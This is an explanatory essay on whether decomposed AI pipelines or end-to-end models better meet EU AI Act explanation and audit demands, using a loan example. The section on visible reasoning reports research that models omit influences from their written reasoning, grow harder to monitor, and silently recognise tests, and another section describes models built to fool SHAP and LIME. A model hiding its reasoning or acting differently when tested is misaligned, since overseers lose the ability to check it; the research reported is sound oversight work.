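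Adding a reviewer can also make a pipeline much less accurate. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains in which one model proposes an answer, a second revises it and a third reviews it. On 127 programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was right 99.2 per cent of the time. When a Claude model and then GPT-4o revised its answers, accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent. With a structured handoff, which validated each output and passed it on in a fixed format, the same three models in the same order scored 99.2 per cent. Testing each model separately could not have revealed the difference between these two systems.

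In long tasks, one mistake can make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this accounted for 20 to 48 per cent of failures, depending on which of three agent tests was used. But splitting a task can make each step more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) relies on making every step as small as possible, though it assumes that someone has already worked out the steps.

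### Losses at the handoff

A pipeline can fail even if no stage makes a mistake. For example, an applicant's third payslip might be low because of two weeks' unpaid leave. The extraction model copies the figure correctly, but its table has no column for leave. The income estimate is a correct average of the figures, and the risk network gives a reasonable score for someone with that income. The bank then refuses a person it would have wanted as a customer.

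*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss on mathematics problems, using two versions of four-stage pipelines. In the first version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the second, it also received the original problem. With the small open model Gemma 3 12B, the first version solved 15.0 per cent of the problems and the second 55.5 per cent. A single call to the same model solved 79.5 per cent.

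Much of the loss depended on the wording of one instruction. A three-stage pipeline lost 36.5 percentage points when one stage was told to list the numerical quantities and the question. The loss fell to 7 points when that stage was also told to keep "every relationship stated between them". The models were all fairly small, but a newer one that solved 86.5 per cent of the problems in a single call still lost 37 points in the four-stage pipeline.

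But showing every stage the original problem has a drawback for auditors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the recorded steps were more faithful when the calls that answered the subquestions couldn't see the original problem.

### Improving one part can make the system worse

A learned component adapts to its inputs, including their faults. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of its examples, engineers train a model with a badly calibrated input. If someone later corrects that input, the model suddenly does worse.

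In the loan pipeline, suppose the extraction model has missed some overtime and read everyone's pay 5 per cent too low. The risk network learned from those readings, so its score for a recorded income of 2,200 euros fits someone who really earns about 2,316. The supplier then fixes the extraction model, which now scores higher on its own test. Every new applicant's recorded income is now higher than that of similar past borrowers, so the network underestimates the risk and the bank lends too freely until it retrains the network.

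In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested how much a real pipeline for captioning photographs would improve if its components were better. A detector listed words that seemed to fit the picture, a language model turned them into 500 likely captions without seeing the picture, and a ranker chose the best one. For 1,000 images, the researchers paid online workers to correct a component's output, fed the corrections into the rest of the pipeline, and had people judge the final captions.

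| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities didn't help. The drop of 0.7 points amounts to only seven images and could be chance, but the researchers could see why the captions hadn't improved. The language model often failed to make a sensible sentence from the corrected words, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the computer, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and mentioned a person instead.

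These examples make the components look more interdependent than they were on average. The separate gains from correcting the detector, the language model and the ranker add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all three together. Still, the system's designers had expected the detector to be the best component to improve, and the ranker turned out to be a better choice.

Retraining the later stages doesn't always solve the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that estimates distances from a pair of camera images and uses them to detect cars. The researchers replaced the distance model with one whose average error on its own test was lower (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the car detector to match, but the detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8. The new distance model was better at close range and worse further away, where most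 of the cars were. With perfect distances the score would have been 68.1, so a better part can help a great deal, provided its test measures the kind of accuracy that the next stage depends on.

### Fair stages and an unfair result

Fairness doesn't reliably carry over from the parts to the whole either. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mainly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. For any two people *u* and *v*,

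|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*),

where *p* is a person's chance of a favourable result and *D* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two differ in ways that matter for the decision.

Suppose two loan applicants differ by 0.4, and a check is fair if their chances of passing differ by no more than that. A first check passes one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. The gap is exactly 0.4, so the check is fair. A second, independent check has the same probabilities and is fair too. If the bank lends only to people who pass both, the applicants' chances of getting a loan are 0.81 and 0.25. The gap is now 0.56, so the combination is unfair.

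The general pattern for two such checks is

*p*ᵤ² − *p*ᵥ² = (*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ)(*p*ᵤ + *p*ᵥ),

so the gap grows when the two original chances add up to more than 1 and shrinks when they add up to less. With chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the combined gap would be only 0.24. An auditor who looks at one check can't tell which will happen without knowing how the bank combines it with the other.

Dwork and Ilvento also prove that some combinations are fair. If people need only one acceptance from two fair lenders that decide independently, the result stays fair as long as everyone has at least an even chance of acceptance from each. Carefully combining components that seem unfair on their own can also produce a fair system. Neither a pass nor a fail on a component's fairness test therefore settles whether the whole system is fair. The main practical difficulty is *D*, because lenders and regulators would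 have to agree on how similar any two applicants are.

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, looked for such effects in groups of three language models that discussed a case until they agreed. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one measure of bias was the gap in accuracy between men and women. In one group, the models had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 points individually, but the group's gap was 13.3 or 13.6, depending on how the discussion worked. Another group was less biased than any of its members. Discussion usually narrowed the gap slightly, but across all the measures of bias there were occasional large increases, up to tenfold. The income test covered only 488 people, so a two-point rise may be partly chance, and models in a discussion aren't stages in a pipeline. Even so, the members'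 scores didn't reliably predict the group's.

Security has a similar problem. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two components may together reach a forbidden outcome that neither could reach alone, if the outcome needs a combination of abilities. For example, if one component can read customer files but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read the files, neither will leak the files alone, but they might when connected.

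### Why engineers still rely on parts

Some failures are too rare to measure by testing the whole system. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs, engineers would need about three million runs without a failure. If the system fails only when two independent safeguards both fail, engineers need only show that each safeguard fails less than once in a thousand runs, which takes a few thousand runs of each without a failure. But if the second safeguard misses a tenth of the cases that the first misses, the system could fail once in ten thousand runs, a hundred times more often than if the safeguards were independent. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues found would be a serious problem here.

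For components that work in sequence, engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component gets a contract, made up of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines a run as satisfying the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Engineers check each component against its contract, then check that each guarantee is strong enough to satisfy the next component's assumption.

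| Stage | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Document extraction | Three legible payslips in a known format | Each pay figure is within 1 euro of the payslip |
| Income estimate | Three pay figures, each within 1 euro | The average is within 1 euro |

An auditor can conclude from these two contracts, without testing the two stages together, that the risk network receives an income within one euro of the correct average whenever the payslips are legible and in a known format. If the extraction model meets its contract only 98 per cent of the time, the conclusion holds at least 98 per cent of the time. If four stages each fail to meet their contracts on 2 per cent of files, at most 8 per cent of files are affected, however the failures overlap, so the 92 per cent from the start of this section becomes a minimum.

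This reasoning supports a claim about the whole only under some demanding conditions:

- *Someone can write the guarantee down.* Sculley and colleagues point out that developers use machine learning precisely where they can't specify the desired behaviour in ordinary code. There is no document showing the correct default risk for one applicant. A partial guarantee may be possible, as in the credit model by Chen and colleagues, where a worse outside risk estimate can never improve the result.
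- *The component keeps its guarantee on every input that the assumption allows.* Engineers can prove this for an average. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), mathematical verification generally works only for neural networks of modest size. For larger ones, engineers have to estimate a success rate from tests, and the estimate holds only for similar inputs.
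- *The handoff preserves meaning.* *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient without this. Leakage can break this condition even when every figure is accurate.
- *The assumption holds in use.* The contract promises nothing about a payslip in an unfamiliar format. The bank can add a check that sends such files to a person.

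The extraction model can come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because people can compare its output with the payslips. The risk network can't, though it allows partial guarantees. The conditions would be even harder to meet in a pipeline of language-model calls that exchange free text, because a program can't easily check whether a summary of the applicant's finances is fair.

Some researchers still want to extend contracts to such systems. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that language-model agents can fail in too many ways to list in advance, so tests alone can't establish that they are safe. That is also a reason not to rely only on tests of the whole system. But this is a position paper, and a contract doesn't help much with failures that nobody thought to include in it.

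### What an auditor has to test

Recent work on assurance mostly supports testing both the components and the whole system. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems, argues that component tests are necessary but that evidence must also cover complete runs, because failures often come from interactions among models, tools and people. *QUIVER* (2026) explains that a component's results on hand-picked inputs may not predict its performance on the inputs it receives from earlier stages, while a test of the whole system shows that something is wrong but not where. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a pipeline in which 46 per cent of the failures at one stage came from faulty output by the model before it.

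An auditor of the loan pipeline would run a sample of real applications from start to finish, compare the decisions with those of careful underwriters, and look for unfair differences in the final decisions. Saving every intermediate output would let the auditor test each component on the inputs it actually receives. The European Commission's draft rule counts components that jointly influence a decision as one system, which also supports testing the whole pipeline.

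This removes much of the saving that decomposition seemed to offer. Suppose a test of the whole costs 40,000 euros for either design, and a test of one component costs 8,000 (both invented figures). Auditing the end-to-end model then costs 40,000 euros, while auditing a pipeline with four components costs 72,000. The extra tests can show where a fault lies, and they can be much faster than testing the whole. A bank can compare thousands of payslips with the extracted figures in a few days, but it may wait four years to learn whether a borrower repays.

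A pipeline could save the most testing during updates because, on Schnurr's reading of EU product rules, a provider can skip tests on anything that a change doesn't affect. But with learned components, the provider may have to retest the whole pipeline to find out what the change affects. For instance, a new risk network will change some of the scores, and an auditor would need to see how that affects the final decisions.

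## How end-to-end models meet demands for explanation

Auditing a pipeline can cost more than auditing a single model, so a transparency law would favour pipelines mainly if the owners of single models had no acceptable way to comply. Those owners could try offering the counterfactuals that the CJEU was willing to consider, estimating how much each input contributed to a score, showing the reasoning a language model writes, examining the model's internal activity, or letting outsiders test it.

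### Dividing a score among the inputs

SHAP, the feature-attribution method that put 2.4 percentage points of the refused applicant's extra risk down to income and 1.4 to debts, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group whose members cooperate. If a model has *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

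The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction given only those inputs. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are two orders, so the bracket is always ½, as in the earlier calculation.

Most models can't simply leave an input blank. The software fills the gap with values from other people and averages the results, and someone has to choose those people. The earlier calculation used all applicants. Here it is again beside a comparison with people who only just passed (the new figures are invented):

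| What the model knows | Predicted risk, compared with all applicants | Predicted risk, compared with people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Income only | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Debts only | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Both | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| **Share for income** | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
| **Share for debts** | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |

In the last column, income gets ½ × (6.0 − 5.8) + ½ × (7.8 − 7.2) = 0.4. People who just passed also had low incomes, so income hardly distinguishes this applicant from them. The main reason for the refusal is now debts, although both calculations are correct and the model, the applicant and the score haven't changed.

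The 23 inputs in FICO's data have about 8.4 million combinations, so the software usually works from a sample. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the defaults as 500 extra queries per explanation for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. This takes little compute for a small risk network. A bank that used a large language model to decide on loans would need half a million extra calls to explain 1,000 refusals with SHAP.

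### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Different explanation methods can give different answers even about whether an input raises or lowers a prediction. Rawal and colleagues used SHAP and their own method, Rule of Thumb, to explain a model's estimate that a 30-year-old had a 23.5 per cent chance of diabetes. Both methods ranked glucose as the most important input, but age raised the estimate according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. SHAP measures how the prediction changes when age moves from its average to 30. Rule of Thumb measures how much, on average, learning the person's age should change someone's guess at the prediction.

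A developer looking for a bug can work with several different explanations, but a refused loan applicant is in a weaker position because the bank chooses the explanation method and would rather not have its decision overturned. Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that explanations computed after the fact are unsuitable for such disputes. An explanation can only refer to what is in the model's data, so if there is no column for unpaid leave, no method can give unpaid leave as the reason. Even within the data, there is no single correct explanation to check the bank's against. The bank therefore has enough freedom to get both an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest, without having to trick any particular method.

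That freedom has limits. In the FinRegLab tests, the best SHAP tools did far better than choosing four inputs at random, so a fairly simple test could expose a lender that gave an arbitrary reason. The lender could still pick the most convenient of several defensible reasons. A regulator could prevent much of this by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance, but the CFPB's commentary lets lenders choose.

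Outright deception is harder to deal with. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt credit and criminal-justice models that decide by gender or race but behave differently on the artificial data that SHAP and LIME create. With one exception in ten experiments, SHAP and LIME ranked gender or race as the most important input in at most 5 per cent of cases. Rule of Thumb, which uses only real cases, did so in over 89 per cent. Earlier researchers had designed this attack to defeat methods like SHAP and LIME, so Rule of Thumb may not do as well against an attack aimed at it.

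### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Explanation tools differ a good deal in how well they suit particular legal duties. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten widely cited methods that work on almost any model. They gave each a mark from 1 to 5 on seven properties:

- *Faithfulness:* it names no irrelevant inputs, misses no relevant ones, and covers the model's full rationale.
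- *Robustness:* it gives similar explanations for similar cases, and is hard to manipulate.
- *Complexity:* it is brief, and it is detailed.

A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The final score is the average over the required groups, as a fraction of the maximum.

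SHAP, for example, scores 0.80 under Article 86, the affected person's right to an explanation. This is the average of its scores for faithfulness, robustness and brevity. It gets full marks (1.0) on the two faithfulness properties that the team thinks the article requires. It gets 4 out of 5 for both stability (mandatory, weight 1) and resistance to manipulation (partly required, weight 0.5), so its robustness is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 4 out of 5, or 0.8. It gets 3 out of 5 for brevity, or 0.6.

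| Duty | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |
| Instructions and human oversight (Articles 13–14) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build if-then rules, partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one input, and Anchors looks for a short rule that nearly always leads to the same result. By the same formula, the counterfactual tool DiCE also scores 0.67 on Article 86, while LIME scores only 0.40. DiCE falls short of full marks mainly because it can return a different counterfactual each time it runs.

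These scores rank the methods but don't show that any of them complies. ChatGPT produced the first set of scores, and the researchers changed every one, but the final scores are still expert opinion. SHAP's maximum score for faithfulness applies only to exact Shapley values, which a bank usually can't calculate for a large neural network. If Schnurr is right about Article 13, many providers won't need any of the ten methods.

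Authorities might also accept poor explanations. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European specialists in law, compliance and AI. Several complained that the Act is unclear about what counts as an adequate explanation, and one feared "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". Another found SHAP too technical for most users. Eight people, out of 50 invited, can't represent the industry. But if that fear is justified, a company can add a superficial explanation tool to its end-to-end model and has no legal reason to rebuild it as a pipeline.

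### Reasoning that the model writes itself

If the bank's end-to-end model is a language model, it may produce visible reasoning before it answers. It might write that average pay is 2,293 euros, that debts take up 310 euros of that, and that the loan is too risky. This reasoning closely resembles the pipeline's trace, and in this case it would even expose the misread payslip.

But the pipeline's lending rule can use only the recorded figures, while the language model has access to the whole file as it writes and performs internal calculations that never appear in the text. It could write "2,293" and base its answer on something else.

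*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researchers added biasing hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

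Both models are now old, but newer ones seem to be making the problem worse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) described visible reasoning as an imperfect but promising way to spot an AI system's intent to misbehave, and warned that it might not last. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

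OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more problems it can solve without writing down its reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Later training by trial and error, or on text that other models wrote, can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. The study treats these as imperfect indicators, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and solving problems without written reasoning.

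This research is about catching AI agents that misbehave, but much the same difficulty applies to explaining a loan refusal. If a model can judge a loan file without writing anything, the text it does write is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. A bank could test the text, for example by planting a mistake in it, but it would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model. A pipeline of language-model calls has the same problem within each call, but the text passed between calls can be better evidence if each stage receives only the previous stage's output.

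### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to get around this problem by studying the numbers inside the network. For years, Anthropic's team worked towards a full account of how a model's parts produce its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is easier. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in some of its monitors, though Lindsey doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had also given up on full reverse-engineering as its main goal.

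*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns a piece of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for getting close to the original numbers. A vague description would fail because it would give the second copy too little information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and other methods supported the finding.

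Still, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true in the ordinary sense. As with the jointly trained income estimate, the first copy could put information into words that mean something different to a human reader. The descriptions become more informative over training, so they can give an investigator good leads, but a bank would be unwise to put one in a refusal letter. Most companies that use closed commercial models couldn't produce one anyway, since only the supplier can see the internal activity.

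Other researchers have returned to single neurons, the small units inside a network, which many had considered too muddled to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in its main processing layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Short descriptions of neurons distinguished passages that activated them from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text makes this a fairly easy test. These researchers work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of cases.

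Auditors can examine a model's neurons to look for hidden behaviours. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped to uncover such behaviours, although they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the job. Explaining why a model refused a particular loan is much harder. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a lending decision depends on many facts.

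### Models designed to be readable

Developers can also train a language model to be easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues did this by forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left everything else intact, the model did much worse at the task, which is good evidence that the model was using that circuit to do it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can also be explained one by one.

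Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, which makes them impractical for almost any business. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. This might eventually let researchers study a useful model through a readable copy, but they would have to show that the copy works the same way.

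Concept-based language models, which apply the concept bottleneck design to text, seem to sacrifice much less performance, at least on narrow tasks. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues found in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) that their models were competitive with ordinary ones at classifying text. Leakage is a risk here too. A model with a fixed, readable layer in the middle is a small decomposed pipeline, so a law that pushed developers towards this design would favour decomposition.

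### Testing from outside

An auditor can find strong evidence that the bank's model discriminates without seeing its weights or intermediate outputs. Suppose the auditor sends it 1,000 loan files twice, changing only the applicant's first name from a man's to a woman's. The two answers match for 917 files, but the model refuses only the woman for 62 and only the man for 21. If the mismatches were random, they would split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 audits.

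The same test can also clear a system of suspected bias. Rawal and colleagues repeated an earlier study that used GPT-4.1-nano to filter job applications and varied the names and political views on otherwise identical CVs. They confirmed that race, gender and politics made a negligible difference on those data.

Auditors who can't send their own queries have to rely on decisions the system has already made. A common workaround is to train a second model to mimic the system and then explain the mimic. Rawal and colleagues tried this on Amazon's product rankings, using listings that the news organisation The Markup had collected. Two mimics each predicted the rankings with 69 per cent accuracy, but SHAP gave different accounts of what mattered in each. Amazon could have dismissed either account as a quirk of the mimic.

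Rule of Thumb works directly from the recorded inputs and outputs, so it needs no mimic. It found that products sold by Amazon itself tended to rank differently from others, which the mimics' explanations had missed. But the factors it finds predict a ranking and may not cause it. For example, products sold by Amazon might rank higher because they arrive sooner.

Official auditors have more access than journalists. Article 74 of the AI Act gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data, and to its source code if other checks aren't enough. Rawal and colleagues object that this doesn't always let an authority try out new inputs. However, under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request a technical test of the system when the documents aren't enough to determine whether the law has been broken.

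### Which demands the substitutes can meet

The table shows how well these methods currently meet each of the four kinds of legal demand, on the more lenient reading of the AI Act.

| Method | Documentation | Logs | Outputs a deployer can interpret | Reasons for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Partly: shows which inputs matter | No | Yes, for trained staff | Yes in the US, if tested; partly in the EU |
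| Visible reasoning | No | Yes, as an extra entry | Partly | Not by itself |
| Reading internal activity | Partly | No | Not yet | Not yet |
| Sparse models | Partly | No | Not yet | Not yet |
| Concept-based models | Yes | Yes, including the concepts | Yes | Partly |
| Outside tests | Yes, for performance and bias | No | Yes, for general reliability | No, apart from counterfactuals |

The gaps under "Logs" matter little, since Article 12 probably doesn't require a record of what happens inside the model. A bank can also combine methods by putting test results in the technical file, telling loan officers where the model is unreliable, and sending applicants a counterfactual with the main factors from SHAP. If the model takes a table of named inputs, this combination would probably satisfy most of the current rules.

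It is much less likely to be enough if the model reads raw documents, because none of these methods can yet reliably show which income figure the model used. The bank could first extract the figures into a table, but that step would be the first stage of a pipeline.

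## Costs, performance and the market for decomposed systems

Whether a bank goes beyond extracting payslip figures into a table, and divides the rest of its system too, depends mostly on money. Decomposition pays when

compliance costs saved + expected fines avoided + sales kept > performance lost + extra building and running costs.

An expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting it. "Sales kept" means the profit from customers and business partners who would refuse to deal with an opaque system.

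### What compliance costs

The European Commission estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act in April 2021, in the impact assessment for its original proposal. The figures are for an average system made by an average firm:

| Duty | Estimated maximum cost |
|---|---|
| Data requirements | €2,763, once |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390, once |
| Information for users | €3,627, once |
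| Human oversight | €7,764 a year, paid by the organisation using the system |

The one-off costs add up to €10,780. The Commission subtracted about a third for work that companies would do anyway, leaving €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It assumed that a system costs €170,000 to develop. A company that didn't already test its systems for accuracy and robustness would pay another €10,733. An outside review of the technical file would cost €3,000 to €7,500, but the makers of most high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, can do their own assessment.

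Critics thought this was far too low. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that one critic, Ben Mueller, had included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already have one. CEPS (2021), a think tank involved in the original estimates, objected that the critics had applied the costs to all AI investment, when only about 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk. The argument about quality management matters less for banks, because the final Act lets regulated financial institutions meet most of that duty through the governance rules they already follow.

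A company needs a quality management system whether it uses a pipeline or an end-to-end model, so even the critics' figures give little reason to prefer either design. If a pipeline could halve the cost of documentation and user information, the one-time saving would be about €4,000. Larger savings would have to come from costs that the Commission didn't count, such as testing explanation tools and answering refused applicants.

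### A small lender and a large one

Suppose two lenders each build their own system. The small one makes 2,000 loans a year and refuses 1,000 applicants, and the large one makes 400,000 loans and refuses 200,000. The figures below are invented, except the legal limits on fines.

With an end-to-end model, each lender would spend €20,000 a year running and testing explanation tools. One refused applicant in 20 asks for an explanation, and the pipeline saves €25 of staff time on each request. It also retains one borrower in 1,000 who would otherwise go elsewhere, and each borrower retained is worth €300 in profit. But the pipeline lets through two more defaults per 1,000 loans, and each default costs the lender €5,000. It also costs an extra €15,000 a year to maintain, plus 10 cents per application.

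The pipeline also lowers the yearly chance of a fine by half a percentage point. The AI Act caps fines for breaches of most high-risk duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. If the small lender's turnover is €3 million and the large lender's is €1 billion, their maximum fines are €90,000 and €30 million.

| Yearly effect of choosing the pipeline | Small lender | Large lender |
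|---|---|---|
| Explanation tools saved | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Staff time saved | €1,250 | €250,000 |
| Expected fines avoided, at the maximum | €450 | €150,000 |
| Sales kept | €600 | €120,000 |
| **Total gain** | **€22,300** | **€540,000** |
| Cost of extra defaults | €20,000 | €4,000,000 |
| Extra building and running costs | €15,300 | €75,000 |
| **Total loss** | **€35,300** | **€4,075,000** |

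Both lenders choose the end-to-end model, but for different reasons. The small lender's decision is fairly close and depends on fixed costs. It would gain €2,300 a year by switching to a ready-made pipeline with no extra building or running costs. For the large lender, the extra defaults outweigh everything else. It would choose the pipeline only if that led to fewer than about one extra default per 4,300 loans.

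The Commission also expected fixed costs to burden small firms more, because they have fewer systems and customers to spread them over. A small lender would probably buy its system from a vendor. But a vendor that supplies 200 such lenders handles 400,000 loans a year, so it has much the same incentives as the large lender if its customers compare products by default rates.

If the pipeline performed as well as the end-to-end model, both lenders would choose it, and the large one would be €465,000 a year better off. The size of the performance difference therefore matters more than any other figure in the table.

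### Do readable systems perform worse?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, whose team built the two-layer credit model, called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, summarise her evidence that simple methods such as logistic regression often do about as well as deep neural networks on structured data with meaningful features, once someone has prepared the data properly. Rudin also argues more generally that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand.

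On the credit data from FICO, the readable model did at least as well as its rivals, which supports Rudin's view. The larger FinRegLab dataset is less favourable to that view, although constrained models closed much of the performance gap.

End-to-end models have generally outperformed decomposed systems on images, speech and language. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a deep network trained on raw pixels failed to put the right label among its top five guesses for 15.3 per cent of photographs. The runner-up, which used hand-designed image features, failed for 26.2 per cent. Google reported in 2016 that its neural translation system made 60 per cent fewer errors than the phrase-based system it replaced. Single networks have also largely replaced speech recognisers that used separate models for sounds, pronunciation and word order.

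These two bodies of evidence are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. A table of incomes and debts already contains the concepts that matter to a lender, while a photograph of a payslip doesn't. A bank could therefore use a large network to read the documents and a readable model to score the table, and might lose very little accuracy at either stage. It would still lose any useful information the table left out.

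### One agent or several

For systems built on language models, the closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a single agent against four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their outputs together. A centralised team has a coordinator, in a decentralised team the agents discuss the task as equals, and a hybrid team does both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, design and task set, with the same tools and prompts and roughly matched computing budgets.

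| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change, from worst team to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

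Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To craft an item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful. Across all the tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent, and the teams averaged between 11 and 44 turns, compared with 7 for the single agent.

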